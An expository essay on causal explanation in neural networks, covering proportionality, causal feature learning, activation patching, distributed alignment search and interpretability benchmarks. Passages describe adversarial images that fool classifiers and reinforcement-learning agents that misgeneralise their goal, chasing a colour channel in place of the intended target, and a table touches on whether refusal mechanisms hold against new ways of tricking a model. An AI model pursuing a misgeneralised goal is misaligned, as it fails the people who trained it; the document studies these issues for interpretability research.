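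An obvious reply is that scarlet/cyan leaves out nearly every colour. *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* by McDonald develops this reply by requiring a variable's values to cover all the possibilities that are relevant in the setting. Near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, scarlet/cyan meets this requirement, and McDonald accepts that a chip's being scarlet can then cause a peck. Where chips come in every colour, the variable is incomplete, so it isn't an alternative to red/non-red.

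Franklin-Hall anticipated a requirement of this kind and thinks it goes too far in the other direction. A real pigeon would peck for many reasons. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone gives her food, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. The variable "red target, food, tickle or stimulation, versus none of these" covers more possibilities than red/non-red, so by this requirement it should be better still. But nobody explains a peck that way, and listing every possible cause of an event explains very little about any particular case.

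McDonald answers this disjunction problem by also requiring that the values of one variable exclude each other. Sophie can eat while looking at a red target, so food and colour belong in separate variables. Woodward would separate them too, for similar reasons. Yablo suggests weighing proportionality against naturalness, the degree to which a property reflects a real division in the world. *Part II* questions whether naturalness is what matters. Suppose a pigeon pecks at both red and yellow things, and physicists discover that exactly these things reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye cannot distinguish from others. "Red or yellow" would become a more natural category, but it would not explain the pecking any better.

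McDonald's requirement would not break up "red or yellow", because one uniformly coloured target cannot be both. I think this is right for predicting what such a pigeon will do, even though the category looks odd. Michael Strevens, another philosopher discussed in *Part II*, would instead ask whether the various causes work through similar processes. A red target and a tickle presumably do not. Answering his question for a neural network would require examining its internal states.

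### When more detail is useful

Other philosophers question whether fine-grained descriptions have anything wrong with them. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Christopher Hitchcock describes a picture hook that holds up to 20 pounds and a 32-pound picture that falls off it. Let W be the weight and F the outcome, with F = 1 if the picture falls. One can explain the fall with two statements:

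W = 32, and F = g(W), where g(W) is 1 if W is more than 20 and 0 otherwise.

The first statement gives the exact weight, and the second specifies which differences in weight matter. Together they contain all the information in "it weighed more than 20 pounds". Hitchcock prefers W because we can also use it to work out the shipping cost and whether one person can lift the picture, whereas a variable for "more than 20 pounds" is useful only for this hook.

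In reply, Woodward accepts that a variable with several effects may need a more detailed description than any one of those effects requires. But he maintains that the description can omit detail that makes no difference to the effects of interest. For example, one can explain the pressure of a dilute gas by its temperature and volume and ignore the position of each molecule.

The same applies to policies that make several decisions. A driving system might brake whenever the car ahead is closer than 20 metres, and brake harder the closer that car is. "Closer than 20 metres" is detailed enough to explain whether the system brakes, but explaining how hard requires the distance. The right level of detail depends on the effect variable, as the answer did when we asked whether the robot used its lamp.

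### Grouping inputs by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, propose a way to construct the feature from the decisions themselves. Their approach, causal feature learning, starts with the most detailed description available, such as every pixel of an image, and merges any two inputs that have the same effect. If T is the behaviour and I is the image, images i and j belong together if and only if

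P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

Here "man" means setting the image without changing anything else. Each resulting group is one value of what Chalupka and colleagues call the visual cause of the behaviour.

The formula needs manipulation because part of an image, like the barometer's needle, can predict the behaviour without causing it. In the paper's main example, two hidden coin tosses determine whether an image contains a vertical bar and whether it contains a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but the coin toss that produces it also makes the behaviour more likely by another route. The vertical bar would therefore matter when grouping images by what they predict, but not when grouping them by what they cause.

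If a network receives only the image, no hidden route like this can exist, so its output for a given image is the same whether a camera took the picture or an experimenter drew it.

We can work through the method on a hue scale, which runs in a circle from 0° to 360° with pure red at 0°. Suppose Sophie pecks with probability 0.9 at hues from 340° through 0° to 15°, and with probability 0.1 at all other hues.

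| Hue | Colour | Probability of a peck |
|---|---|---|
| 348° | crimson | 0.9 |
| 8° | scarlet | 0.9 |
| 60° | yellow | 0.1 |
| 120° | green | 0.1 |
| 180° | cyan | 0.1 |

The grouping has two parts, which we would call red and non-red. Sophie's responses alone determine the boundaries, so nobody had to suggest "red" in advance.

Setting the target to red gives a probability of 0.9 whichever shade of red the experimenter picks, and setting it to non-red gives 0.1 whichever other color they pick. Spirtes and Scheines call such effects determinate. Setting the target to "non-scarlet" has no determinate effect, because the probability is 0.9 for crimson and 0.1 for cyan. Total cholesterol had the same problem. Causal feature learning picks the coarsest grouping in which every value has a determinate effect.

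### How much difference counts?

This result depends on Sophie's probabilities jumping at the boundaries. If they fell smoothly from 0.9 at pure red to 0.1 at yellow, hues of 10° and 11° would have different effects and belong in different groups, so no group would correspond to "red". Network outputs usually vary smoothly, so requiring exactly equal effects can put almost every input in its own group.

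A coarser effect variable helps keep unnecessary detail out of the feature. The robot's score is different in each of its four situations, so grouping them by score keeps all four separate. Grouping them by the direction it turns gives two groups, fruit on the left and fruit on the right, regardless of the lamp.

Another option is to ignore small differences. Kinney and Lombrozo imagine that smoking Marlboros carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking other brands. Someone who wants to avoid cancer still needs only the variable smoker/non-smoker. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, criticise causal feature learning along these lines. They argue that it sometimes keeps distinctions that practical considerations would remove, and sometimes removes distinctions that practical considerations would keep. Woodward, replying to Kinney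 and Lombrozo, finds it plausible that people make such trade-offs but doubts that there is one correct way to make them. A tester can at least state the tolerance, for instance by treating two forms as equivalent if the model's approval probabilities differ by less than 0.01. (Such a rule needs care, since a chain of tiny differences can add up to a large one.)

A correct grouping can also be uninformative. If we include the junctions without fruit, where the robot follows the lamp, the group for right turns becomes "fruit on the right, or no fruit and the lamp on the right". This is Franklin-Hall's disjunction problem in a network with two hidden units. More generally, if a policy always makes the same decision on the same input and we group inputs by decision, each group is the set of inputs that lead to that decision. "The robot turned right because it was in a situation where it turns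 right" is true but useless. Someone still has to find a description of the group that people can apply to new situations.

### An answer to Franklin-Hall

The original form of causal feature learning can't assess scarlet/cyan, because it compares only variables that divide up the same set of inputs, and scarlet/cyan leaves out most hues. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, a 2024 paper in the journal *Erkenntnis*, removes this limitation by redefining when one variable is finer than another. Under the new definition, each value of the finer variable must guarantee some value of the coarser one, and each value of the coarser variable must have at least one finer value that guarantees it. Anything scarlet is red and anything cyan is non-red, so scarlet/cyan counts as finer than red/non-red, even though it has no value for green.

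A variable is then proportional if all its values have determinate effects and this is not true of any coarser version of it. The variable scarlet/cyan is not proportional, because red/non-red is coarser and its values also have determinate effects.

The paper also explains why one should prefer the coarser variable. Suppose that red/non-red has determinate effects and makes a difference to pecking. Scarlet things are red, so they have the effect that all red things have, and cyan things have the effect that all non-red things have. Since those effects differ, scarlet/cyan also makes a difference, as does any other pair of a red shade and a non-red color, such as crimson/green. The claim about red/non-red therefore entails all of these finer claims.

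The claim about scarlet/cyan does not imply the claim about red/non-red. A pigeon that pecked only at scarlet would satisfy the claim about scarlet/cyan but not the one about red/non-red, because setting the target to red would produce a peck only if the shade was scarlet. An experimenter who has shown a pigeon only a scarlet chip and a cyan one cannot tell whether it pecks at any shade of red, as Sophie does, or only at scarlet.

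I find this a convincing answer to the scarlet/cyan objection, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If we consider only hues as inputs, the account selects red/non-red. If we also consider whether Sophie has food, "non-red" no longer has a determinate effect, because she pecks at a green target when someone feeds her. The coarsest variable with determinate effects is now the disjunctive one. The result depends on which inputs we consider, much as McDonald's result depends on the setting. Touborg's related view about proportionality in general is that if causes must be proportional, they must be so relative to a chosen domain of events.

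### Adversarial images

This choice of inputs matters in practice for adversarial images, which contain changes, often too small for people to notice, that cause a network to misclassify them. Suppose a network classifies a slightly altered 9 as a 0. Causal feature learning groups the altered image with genuine zeros, because it has the same effect on the network's answer. If we were studying people's answers instead, the image would stay with the nines.

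An experiment by Chalupka and colleagues shows how much the two groupings can differ. They trained a network to predict how people would classify handwritten digits, then had a program search for small changes to an image that would alter the network's prediction. People judged the altered images, and the network was trained further on their judgements. As training went on, the changes altered people's answers more often, but they also became larger. Changing people's answers required altering whole strokes, while much smaller changes had been enough to alter the network's prediction. Chalupka and colleagues suggest that such training could be seen as an attempt to make a classifier robust to adversarial images.

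One could conclude from the altered 9 that the network never used the shape of the digit, only some pattern that the altered 9 shares with real zeros. Or one could restrict the inputs to ordinary handwriting, where the network's groups may match the digits almost perfectly. Either response can be right, depending on the purpose. A post office sorting ordinary letters can reasonably say that its network uses the shape of the digits. A bank that expects people to tamper with cheques should include altered images, and will then conclude that its network uses some less familiar pattern.

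### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so the agent could not rely on going to a fixed place. They then replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape.

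The test compares one yellow object with one red one, so it is rather like testing Sophie with scarlet and cyan. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed it up with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes. They first found unintended differences between the objects. The agent received a shrunken version of the screen, in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line.

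Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze in which both shapes stayed visible and came in pure colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set each network's initial weights and its training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original test. But many preferred a *green* line to the yellow gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that starts with how the agent receives colours. A screen image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green.

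| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An idealised agent in a maze with a black background looks for its goal only in the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it cannot see the line, so it goes to the gem, and an observer concludes that it follows colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both equally well and can pick the line, which is the familiar shape. An observer of that trial would conclude that it follows shape.

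With no other object in the maze, this agent would head for a yellow, green, cyan or white line, but not for a red, blue, magenta or black one. Of these eight pure colours, the first four are those in which the green channel is at its maximum. "Yellow" is therefore a true description but too specific, as "scarlet" is for Sophie. "Non-yellow" has no determinate effect, since the agent approaches a green line and ignores a red one. The proportional variable is whether the green channel is on, which does not correspond to an object or to any colour that people have a name for.

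Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels, and the rest split roughly evenly between the two lines. If channels explain the original result, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. One exception preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if both greenness and the shape of the line mattered to its choice.

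The answer therefore differs between agents, even those whose training differed only in the seed. For many of them, a particular colour channel seems to describe the used feature better than "yellow" does, but it isn't the whole explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel could reveal the goal. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel, about half pursued each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected the agents to generalise as intended, and could not explain the split.

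## How can a feature be changed inside the network?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only what their agents saw. An experimenter who has the weights can also change part of the network's internal state during a run and observe the decision. This is called an internal intervention. The difficulty is finding the part of the state that represents the feature.

### Reading a feature and erasing it

A probe can show where the network encodes a feature, but not whether the network uses it. Engineers train the probe separately from the network, and it would be just as accurate if someone cut every connection between the internal state it reads and the network's output.

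An early way to test whether a network uses a feature was to erase the feature and see whether the output changed. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) groups this technique, called concept erasure, with other methods that remove part of a network. In the simplest version, the experimenter trains a linear probe, which reads the feature along some direction w in the space of internal states. If w has length 1, subtracting (w·h)w from the state h removes everything that this probe could read. The experimenter can then train a new probe and repeat the subtraction until no linear probe can read the feature.

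The result depends on whether the probe found the right direction. Suppose the engineer trains a probe for the fruit's position on trials in which the lamp hangs above the fruit. The robot's two hidden units are then always equal, so a probe that averages them makes no mistakes. The engineer therefore erases the direction (1, 1)/√2. Now the engineer puts the fruit and the lamp on opposite sides. The state is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which has no component along the erased direction, so the erasure does nothing and the robot still turns towards the fruit. The engineer could wrongly conclude that the robot ignores the fruit.

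Even a clean erasure, like Harding's test of use, only removes the feature, whereas Woodward's definition requires giving it another value.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes the other value from a second input, called the source. The input that the network is processing is called the base. Suppose the fruit and the lamp are both on the left in the robot's base and both on the right in its source.

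1. Run the network on the source and store part of its internal state. Here we store h1 = +1.
2. Run the network on the base as far as the same place. The state is (−1, −1).
3. Replace the chosen part with the stored value. The state becomes (+1, −1).
4. Let the rest of the network run. The score is 2·1 − 1 = +1, so the robot turns right.
5. Compare this with the ordinary output on the base, a left turn with a score of −3, and with the output we would expect if h1 stood for the fruit's position.

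The robot turns right, as it would if someone had moved only the fruit. Copying h2 instead gives (−1, +1) and a score of −1, so the robot still turns left, as it would if someone had moved only the lamp. Copying both units is whole-state patching, which reproduces the source's score of +3.

Because each copied value comes from the source, it is one the network really produces. Setting h1 to 40 would show only how the network handles a value that no junction causes. But the combination of old and new values may still be unnatural, and it can activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

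### A network that compares two pairs

Step 5 requires a prediction, which we could make by inspection for the robot because it is so simple. For a larger network, the experimenter writes down a small causal model of what the network might be computing. If matching interventions on the small model and the network have matching effects, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task that psychologists give to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of circles is like a pair of squares, and a circle with a square is like a star with a moon. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at the task, but pigeons have not.

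The circuit of matching gates that we met earlier solves it. B1 is 1 if the inputs A1 and A2 match, B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 match, and C is 1 if B1 and B2 match. The same paper gives the weights of a neural network that also solves the task, with four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output:

```
W1 =   1 -1  0  0      W2 =   1 -1  1  0      W3 =   1
      -1  1  0  0             1 -1  1  0             1
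       0  0  1 -1            -1  1  0  1         -0.99
       0  0 -1  1            -1  1  0  1         -0.99
```

Row i holds the weights from unit i of one layer to each unit of the next. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0. (The published W3 lacks the two minus signs. The network needs them to handle two mismatched pairs, and the formula for a larger version in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes them.)

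To see what the network does, let D1 = |A1 − A2| and D2 = |A3 − A4|, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. The first two units of the first layer are both 0 if A1 and A2 match, and otherwise one of them is 1, so they add up to D1. The last two add up to D2. The second layer computes D1 − D2 and D2 − D1, with 0 in place of a negative value, and also D1 and D2 themselves. The output is therefore

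|D1 − D2| − 0.99 · (D1 + D2), or 0 if this is negative.

This comes to 0.01 if exactly one pair matches, and to 0 if both or neither do. We can read 0 as "alike".

To translate the network into the circuit, we set B1 to 1 if the first two units of the first layer are equal, and B2 to 1 if the last two are. We set C to 1 if the output is 0. This translation ignores the second layer, treats each pair of units as one variable, and merges some of that variable's values. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B1 = 0, although they differ in which object had the larger number, just as scarlet and crimson both count as red.

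Now we can state causal abstraction exactly. Let L be the network, H the circuit, τ the translation from network states to circuit values, and ω the matching translation from interventions on the network to interventions on the circuit. Then H is an abstraction of L under this translation if

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the circuit.

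In this example, the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), whose first pair matches, and the source input is (1, 0, 1, 1), whose second pair matches. We copy the values of the last two first-layer units, which correspond to B2, from the source to the base.

| Run | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not alike |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | not alike |
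| Base after the copy | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | alike |

The circuit predicts the same thing. B1 keeps its base value of 1, B2 takes its source value of 1, and C becomes 1. Neither input gives this answer by itself, so it can't be a copy of the source's answer.

The agreement holds only for states that some input produces. If we set the first two units to 5 and the last two to 0, both pairs of units translate to "equal" and the circuit outputs "alike". But the network outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "not alike".

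### Scoring the match

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. The network above has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source. For B2, the network agrees with the circuit on all 256, so the IIA is 100%. They always agree because the last two units affect the output only through their sum, which is 0 if the source's second pair matches and 1 if it doesn't.

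Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline of 50%, which is what copying a part of the network that had no effect would score. This is because the base and the source have the same value of B2 in half of the 256 combinations, so the circuit predicts that the copy will change nothing in those cases.

### Rotating the state space

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own units, but in a trained network a single unit usually contributes to several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "a and b". Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20°, and its output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive value means true.

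| a | b | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The network's output is always correct. Let the base be a = 0, b = 1 and the source a = 1, b = 1. If h1 represented a, copying its value from the source into the base should make the output true. Instead, the copy gives the state (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which means false. The network does represent a, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both units.

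To copy what lies along a direction, or along several, we replace the base state h_b with

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_s is the source state. P is a matrix with one column for each direction, and its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Pᵀ measures how far the source differs from the base along those directions, and P turns the measurements back into a change of state. The new state therefore matches the source along the chosen directions and the base along all others.

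In the example, P has the single column (0.94, 0.34). The source state differs from the base state by (0.94, 0.34), a distance of 1 along this direction. Adding this difference to the base state gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs 0.08, which means true, as predicted.

Someone who doesn't know the weights' pattern in advance has to search for P. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. The experimenter chooses a simple causal model, a place in the network and how many directions to use. DAS starts with arbitrary directions, performs interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs, and measures how far the network's outputs differ from the simple model's predictions. It then adjusts P to reduce the difference, leaving the network's weights fixed, and repeats. A probe is trained to match a feature's value, whereas DAS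 is trained to match the output that the network should give after the feature changes.

### What trained networks contained

To try DAS on the task of comparing pairs, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks that received each object as a list of random numbers. The networks solved the task perfectly, even for objects they had never met. In the first hidden layer of one network, DAS found directions that matched the circuit with B1 and B2 in 100% of interchange interventions. A search through groups of neighbouring units reached only 60%, and the unit-by-unit assignment closest to the directions that DAS had found reached 73%. So the circuit was a good description of these networks only after a rotation of their state space. (The scores are the best of three runs, on the same data that DAS learned from.)

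The state for B1 might instead store the first two objects, leaving later layers to compare them. Copying both objects would then have the same effect on the output as copying the result of a comparison. To test this, the researchers searched the B1 directions for a smaller set that represented the first object alone. The IIA was 50 to 51%, no better than the baseline, which suggests that the network had already compared the objects and kept only the result.

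They got a different answer for BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions in the ninth layer with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word entails the second. But these directions could be split into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model had apparently stored the two words there but had not yet computed the relation between them. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has computed that variable at that point.

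Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. In small networks, DAS could not raise the IIA above chance. But when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, DAS found directions that made the random network's output follow the circuit more often than chance. With enough directions to choose from, DAS can therefore succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

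### How well the methods work on language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares such methods on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It provides the simple causal model and the pairs of inputs, and competitors have to find the part of the state that represents each variable. One set of tests covers facts about cities, such as the country, continent and language of Paris. Another covers the carried 1 when adding two-digit numbers. A third uses multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, with one variable for the position of the correct option and another for the letter the model should print.

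*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on this benchmark. Only one team entered the part about locating variables. It submitted two extensions of DAS that add a non-linear step during training. The table gives each method's IIA, in percent, for the model Llama-3.1 8B at the layer where that method worked best.

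| Variable | Whole state | DAS | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 62 | 83 | 89 |
| City's country | 53 | 64 | 79 |
| City's language | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Carried 1 | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| Position of correct option | 68 | 91 | 94 |
| Letter to print | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Patching the whole state works perfectly for the letter, probably because at some late point the state contains little else that matters to the answer. It does badly on cities because it copies the country, continent and language together, when the aim is to change only one. DAS separates them better, and the new methods improved on DAS by up to 15 percentage points, but they did not help with the carried 1. In another model, Gemma-2 2B, no method scored above 44% on the carried 1.

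The gains from non-linear methods are hard to interpret. Arad and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible method may find any variable, including one that the model doesn't have. It is also unclear whether language models require such methods. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that required a non-linear translation. They describe one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where the direction of a state gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's place in the sequence.

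### When a simple model fits only some inputs

An IIA of 65% for the carried 1 could mean that DAS found the right variable imperfectly, that the model adds in some other way, or that the model carries the 1 on some inputs and does something else on the rest. The robot is a little like the last case, since it turns towards the fruit at junctions with fruit and towards the lamp at junctions without.

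Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied such cases by training GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote a simple causal model for each stage that the sum might pass through. DAS could find each of the three numbers separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. In the layers between, every model of a partial sum fitted some interventions but not others. The model that summed the first two numbers fitted better than those for the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use the third number before reaching it.

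One model fitted perfectly at every layer. Its only internal variable was the total of all three numbers, which it passed straight to the output. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it does not describe how the network computes the total.

Their solution is a combined model, which assigns each input to one of several simple models and gives any remaining inputs to the trivial model. They define the strength of the hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model, and measure its faithfulness by IIA. Increasing strength tends to reduce faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no strength, while assigning every input to one detailed model gives full strength but usually less than perfect faithfulness.

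To assign the inputs, they tested each simple model on pairs of inputs and recorded which interventions succeeded. For each model, they then added inputs to a group, starting with those that had the most successes, as long as the group's IIA stayed above a chosen threshold. They kept the largest group, removed its inputs and repeated the process with the rest.

In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". At the tenth layer, single models covered at most about half of the formulas with an IIA of 100%. One combination of two models covered 75%, and another covered 88%. With a threshold of 80%, single models covered every formula, so combining them did not increase coverage.

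These combinations describe the recorded interventions better, but the results of those interventions also determined the groups. A group may just be "the inputs on which this model works", which would not help predict what the network does with a new formula. To make the group useful, researchers have to describe it independently of those results, for example as "formulas that begin with 'not'", and test that description on inputs not used to form the group.

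### Which evidence supports which claim?

Researchers often describe the results of such experiments more strongly than the experiments justify. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, analysed 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad experiments. For instance, "encodes" can mean that a probe can detect the feature or that the model depends on it.

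They sort claims into the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states predict refusal | Someone can decode refusal from this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
| Changing the states changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new ways of tricking the model |
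| For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It would work for other prompts |

These states could predict the refusal without causing it, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm without causing it. An earlier layer might contain some other property of the request that affects both the states and the refusal.

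Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about the effect of a specific edit, since anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with the edit in place. But their doubt is reasonable for claims about concepts, because the rerun can show that the edit caused a refusal without showing that it changed only the model's assessment of harm.

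Joshi and colleagues also warn against concluding that a part of the network is necessary for a behaviour because changing that part can produce the behaviour. Suppose a robot has two units that both hold the fruit's position, and it turns right if either is positive. When the fruit is on the left, setting one unit to +1 makes the robot turn right. When the fruit is on the right, setting that unit to −1 has no effect, and the robot still turns right because the other unit is positive. An experimenter who tried only the first edit might conclude that this unit alone controls right turns. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse testing whether edits can disrupt a behaviour as well as restore it.

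Even success in both directions does not show that the mechanism is unique. DAS found one set of directions that made the trained networks follow the circuit for comparing pairs, but a different set of directions or a different circuit might have passed the same test.

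## Can any feature be found if the internal variables are chosen freely?

DAS looks for directions in the internal state that behave as a given variable should, so its results depend on which directions it is allowed to use. This is a case of the problem of variable choice, or how to decide which variables a causal account should contain.

The robot's hidden units are h1, for the fruit, and h2, for the lamp. The variables u = h1 + h2 and v = h1 − h2 describe the same states, since we can calculate h1 and h2 from them. The score is 2·h1 + h2 in the first description and 1.5u + 0.5v in the second. In the first description, h1 alone carries the fruit's position, while in the second, moving either the fruit or the lamp changes both u and v.

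*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends a result by Spirtes to systems of linear equations in general. Two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that neither set is the correct one. Eberhardt asks how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can help people choose between them.

### Woodward's criteria

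Woodward argues that the choice of variables depends on the goal, and that some variables are better than others for causal explanation. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists the seven criteria that Woodward proposed in 2016. The examples below apply these criteria to small networks.

1. **It is clear what would happen if someone set the variable.** "Set h1 to +1" is a clear instruction. "Make the robot more confident" is not, until someone specifies which units should change.
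2. **Setting the variable has unambiguous effects.** Setting u to 0 does not determine the turn, which depends on whether h1 or h2 is the positive one.
3. **Someone could set the variable independently of the others.** This holds for h1 and h2, but not for a set containing h1, h2 and u, because nobody can change u while holding the other two fixed.
4. **The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition.** Given its direct causes, each variable must be independent of everything it does not affect. Suppose two units both copy the fruit's position. They always agree, although neither affects the other, so a set that contains both units must also contain the fruit's position.
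5. **The relationships are as close to deterministic as possible.** At junctions with fruit, h1 determines the turn. A variable that records only whether at least one unit is positive does not, because the robot turns right in two of the three situations where this is true.
6. **The relationships are stable when background conditions change.** At junctions with fruit, h1 determines the turn wherever the lamp is. The effect of h2 on the turn is less stable, since it appears only when there is no fruit.
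7. **The resulting graph shows the causal dependencies accurately.** Suppose unit X raises the output directly but lowers it by the same amount through unit Z. A graph of X and the output alone would have no arrow, because the two effects cancel. Adding Z to the graph reveals both routes.

The criteria apply to sets of variables as well as to single variables. The effect of setting u is ambiguous unless we also hold v fixed.

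### Variables that happen to be available

Rice objects that these criteria help only people who want causal explanations, whereas everyone who builds a model is limited by the available methods, data and computing power. Rice calls this the "tyranny of availability" and proposes five criteria of a different kind. Good variables are required by the available methods, have worked on similar problems, connect the model to models at other scales, can be compared with existing measurements, and save computation.

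Rice's main example is a model of a disease spreading among mule deer. Its builders divided the landscape into blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because the data on deer movements came at that scale. Averaging over the blocks cut the time to simulate one year from 45 hours to 3.85 seconds.

Linear maps have similar advantages for people who study networks, since software for finding them exists and training them takes little compute. Rice would accept these as reasons to use linear maps, but not as reasons to believe that they reveal the network's natural parts. At most, these advantages show that a variable is the best of those people could have used. The claim that a network uses a feature is causal, and a variable's convenience does not support it, so Woodward's criteria are more relevant here.

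### Causes relative to a set of variables

Woodward's 2003 definitions of causation are relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. A unit in a network's first layer can therefore be a direct cause of the output if the set leaves out the second layer, but not if the set includes that layer.

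Michael Strevens objected that this makes causation depend on how people choose to represent a system. Woodward replied that only direct causation depends on this choice. On his account, X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if it counts as one in at least one set of variables, whether or not anyone knows of that set.

There is a good case for accepting instead that causal claims are relative to a set of variables. By Woodward's reply, the unit X whose two effects on the output cancel is a cause of the output, because it qualifies in the set that includes Z. But an engineer who knows only about X and the output cannot use this fact, since changing X alone does nothing to the output and the engineer does not know to hold Z fixed. If the purpose of causal knowledge is to show how to change things, we should specify which variables a causal claim concerns. Some boundary is necessary anyway,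 because an intervention has to come from outside the system it changes.

Once someone has chosen the variables, the network's weights determine which interventions change the output, so causal claims are not a matter of opinion even though they depend on that choice. The robot uses the fruit under any description of its hidden units, since moving the fruit reverses the turn. The dependence on chosen variables becomes a serious problem only when people can define the internal variables however they like.

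### Making an idle gate look useful

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows what can go wrong. In the original circuit for comparing two pairs, gates B1 and B2 each compute whether one pair matches, and C compares the results. The alternative circuit replaces B1 and B2 with D1, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and D2, which computes the final answer from all four inputs. C copies D2. No other gate uses D1 as an input, so changing D1 never changes the output.

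Let B1 equal D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they differ. Together, these new variables contain the same information as D1 and D2, and B2 is 1 whenever the second pair matches. The table shows an interchange intervention that copies B2, using the base (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 1, 1) from the earlier example.

| Run | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
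| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (not alike) |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (not alike) |
| Base after copying B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (alike) |

The output matches the original circuit's prediction for this and every other pair of inputs. By this test, the alternative circuit compares each pair separately and then compares the results.

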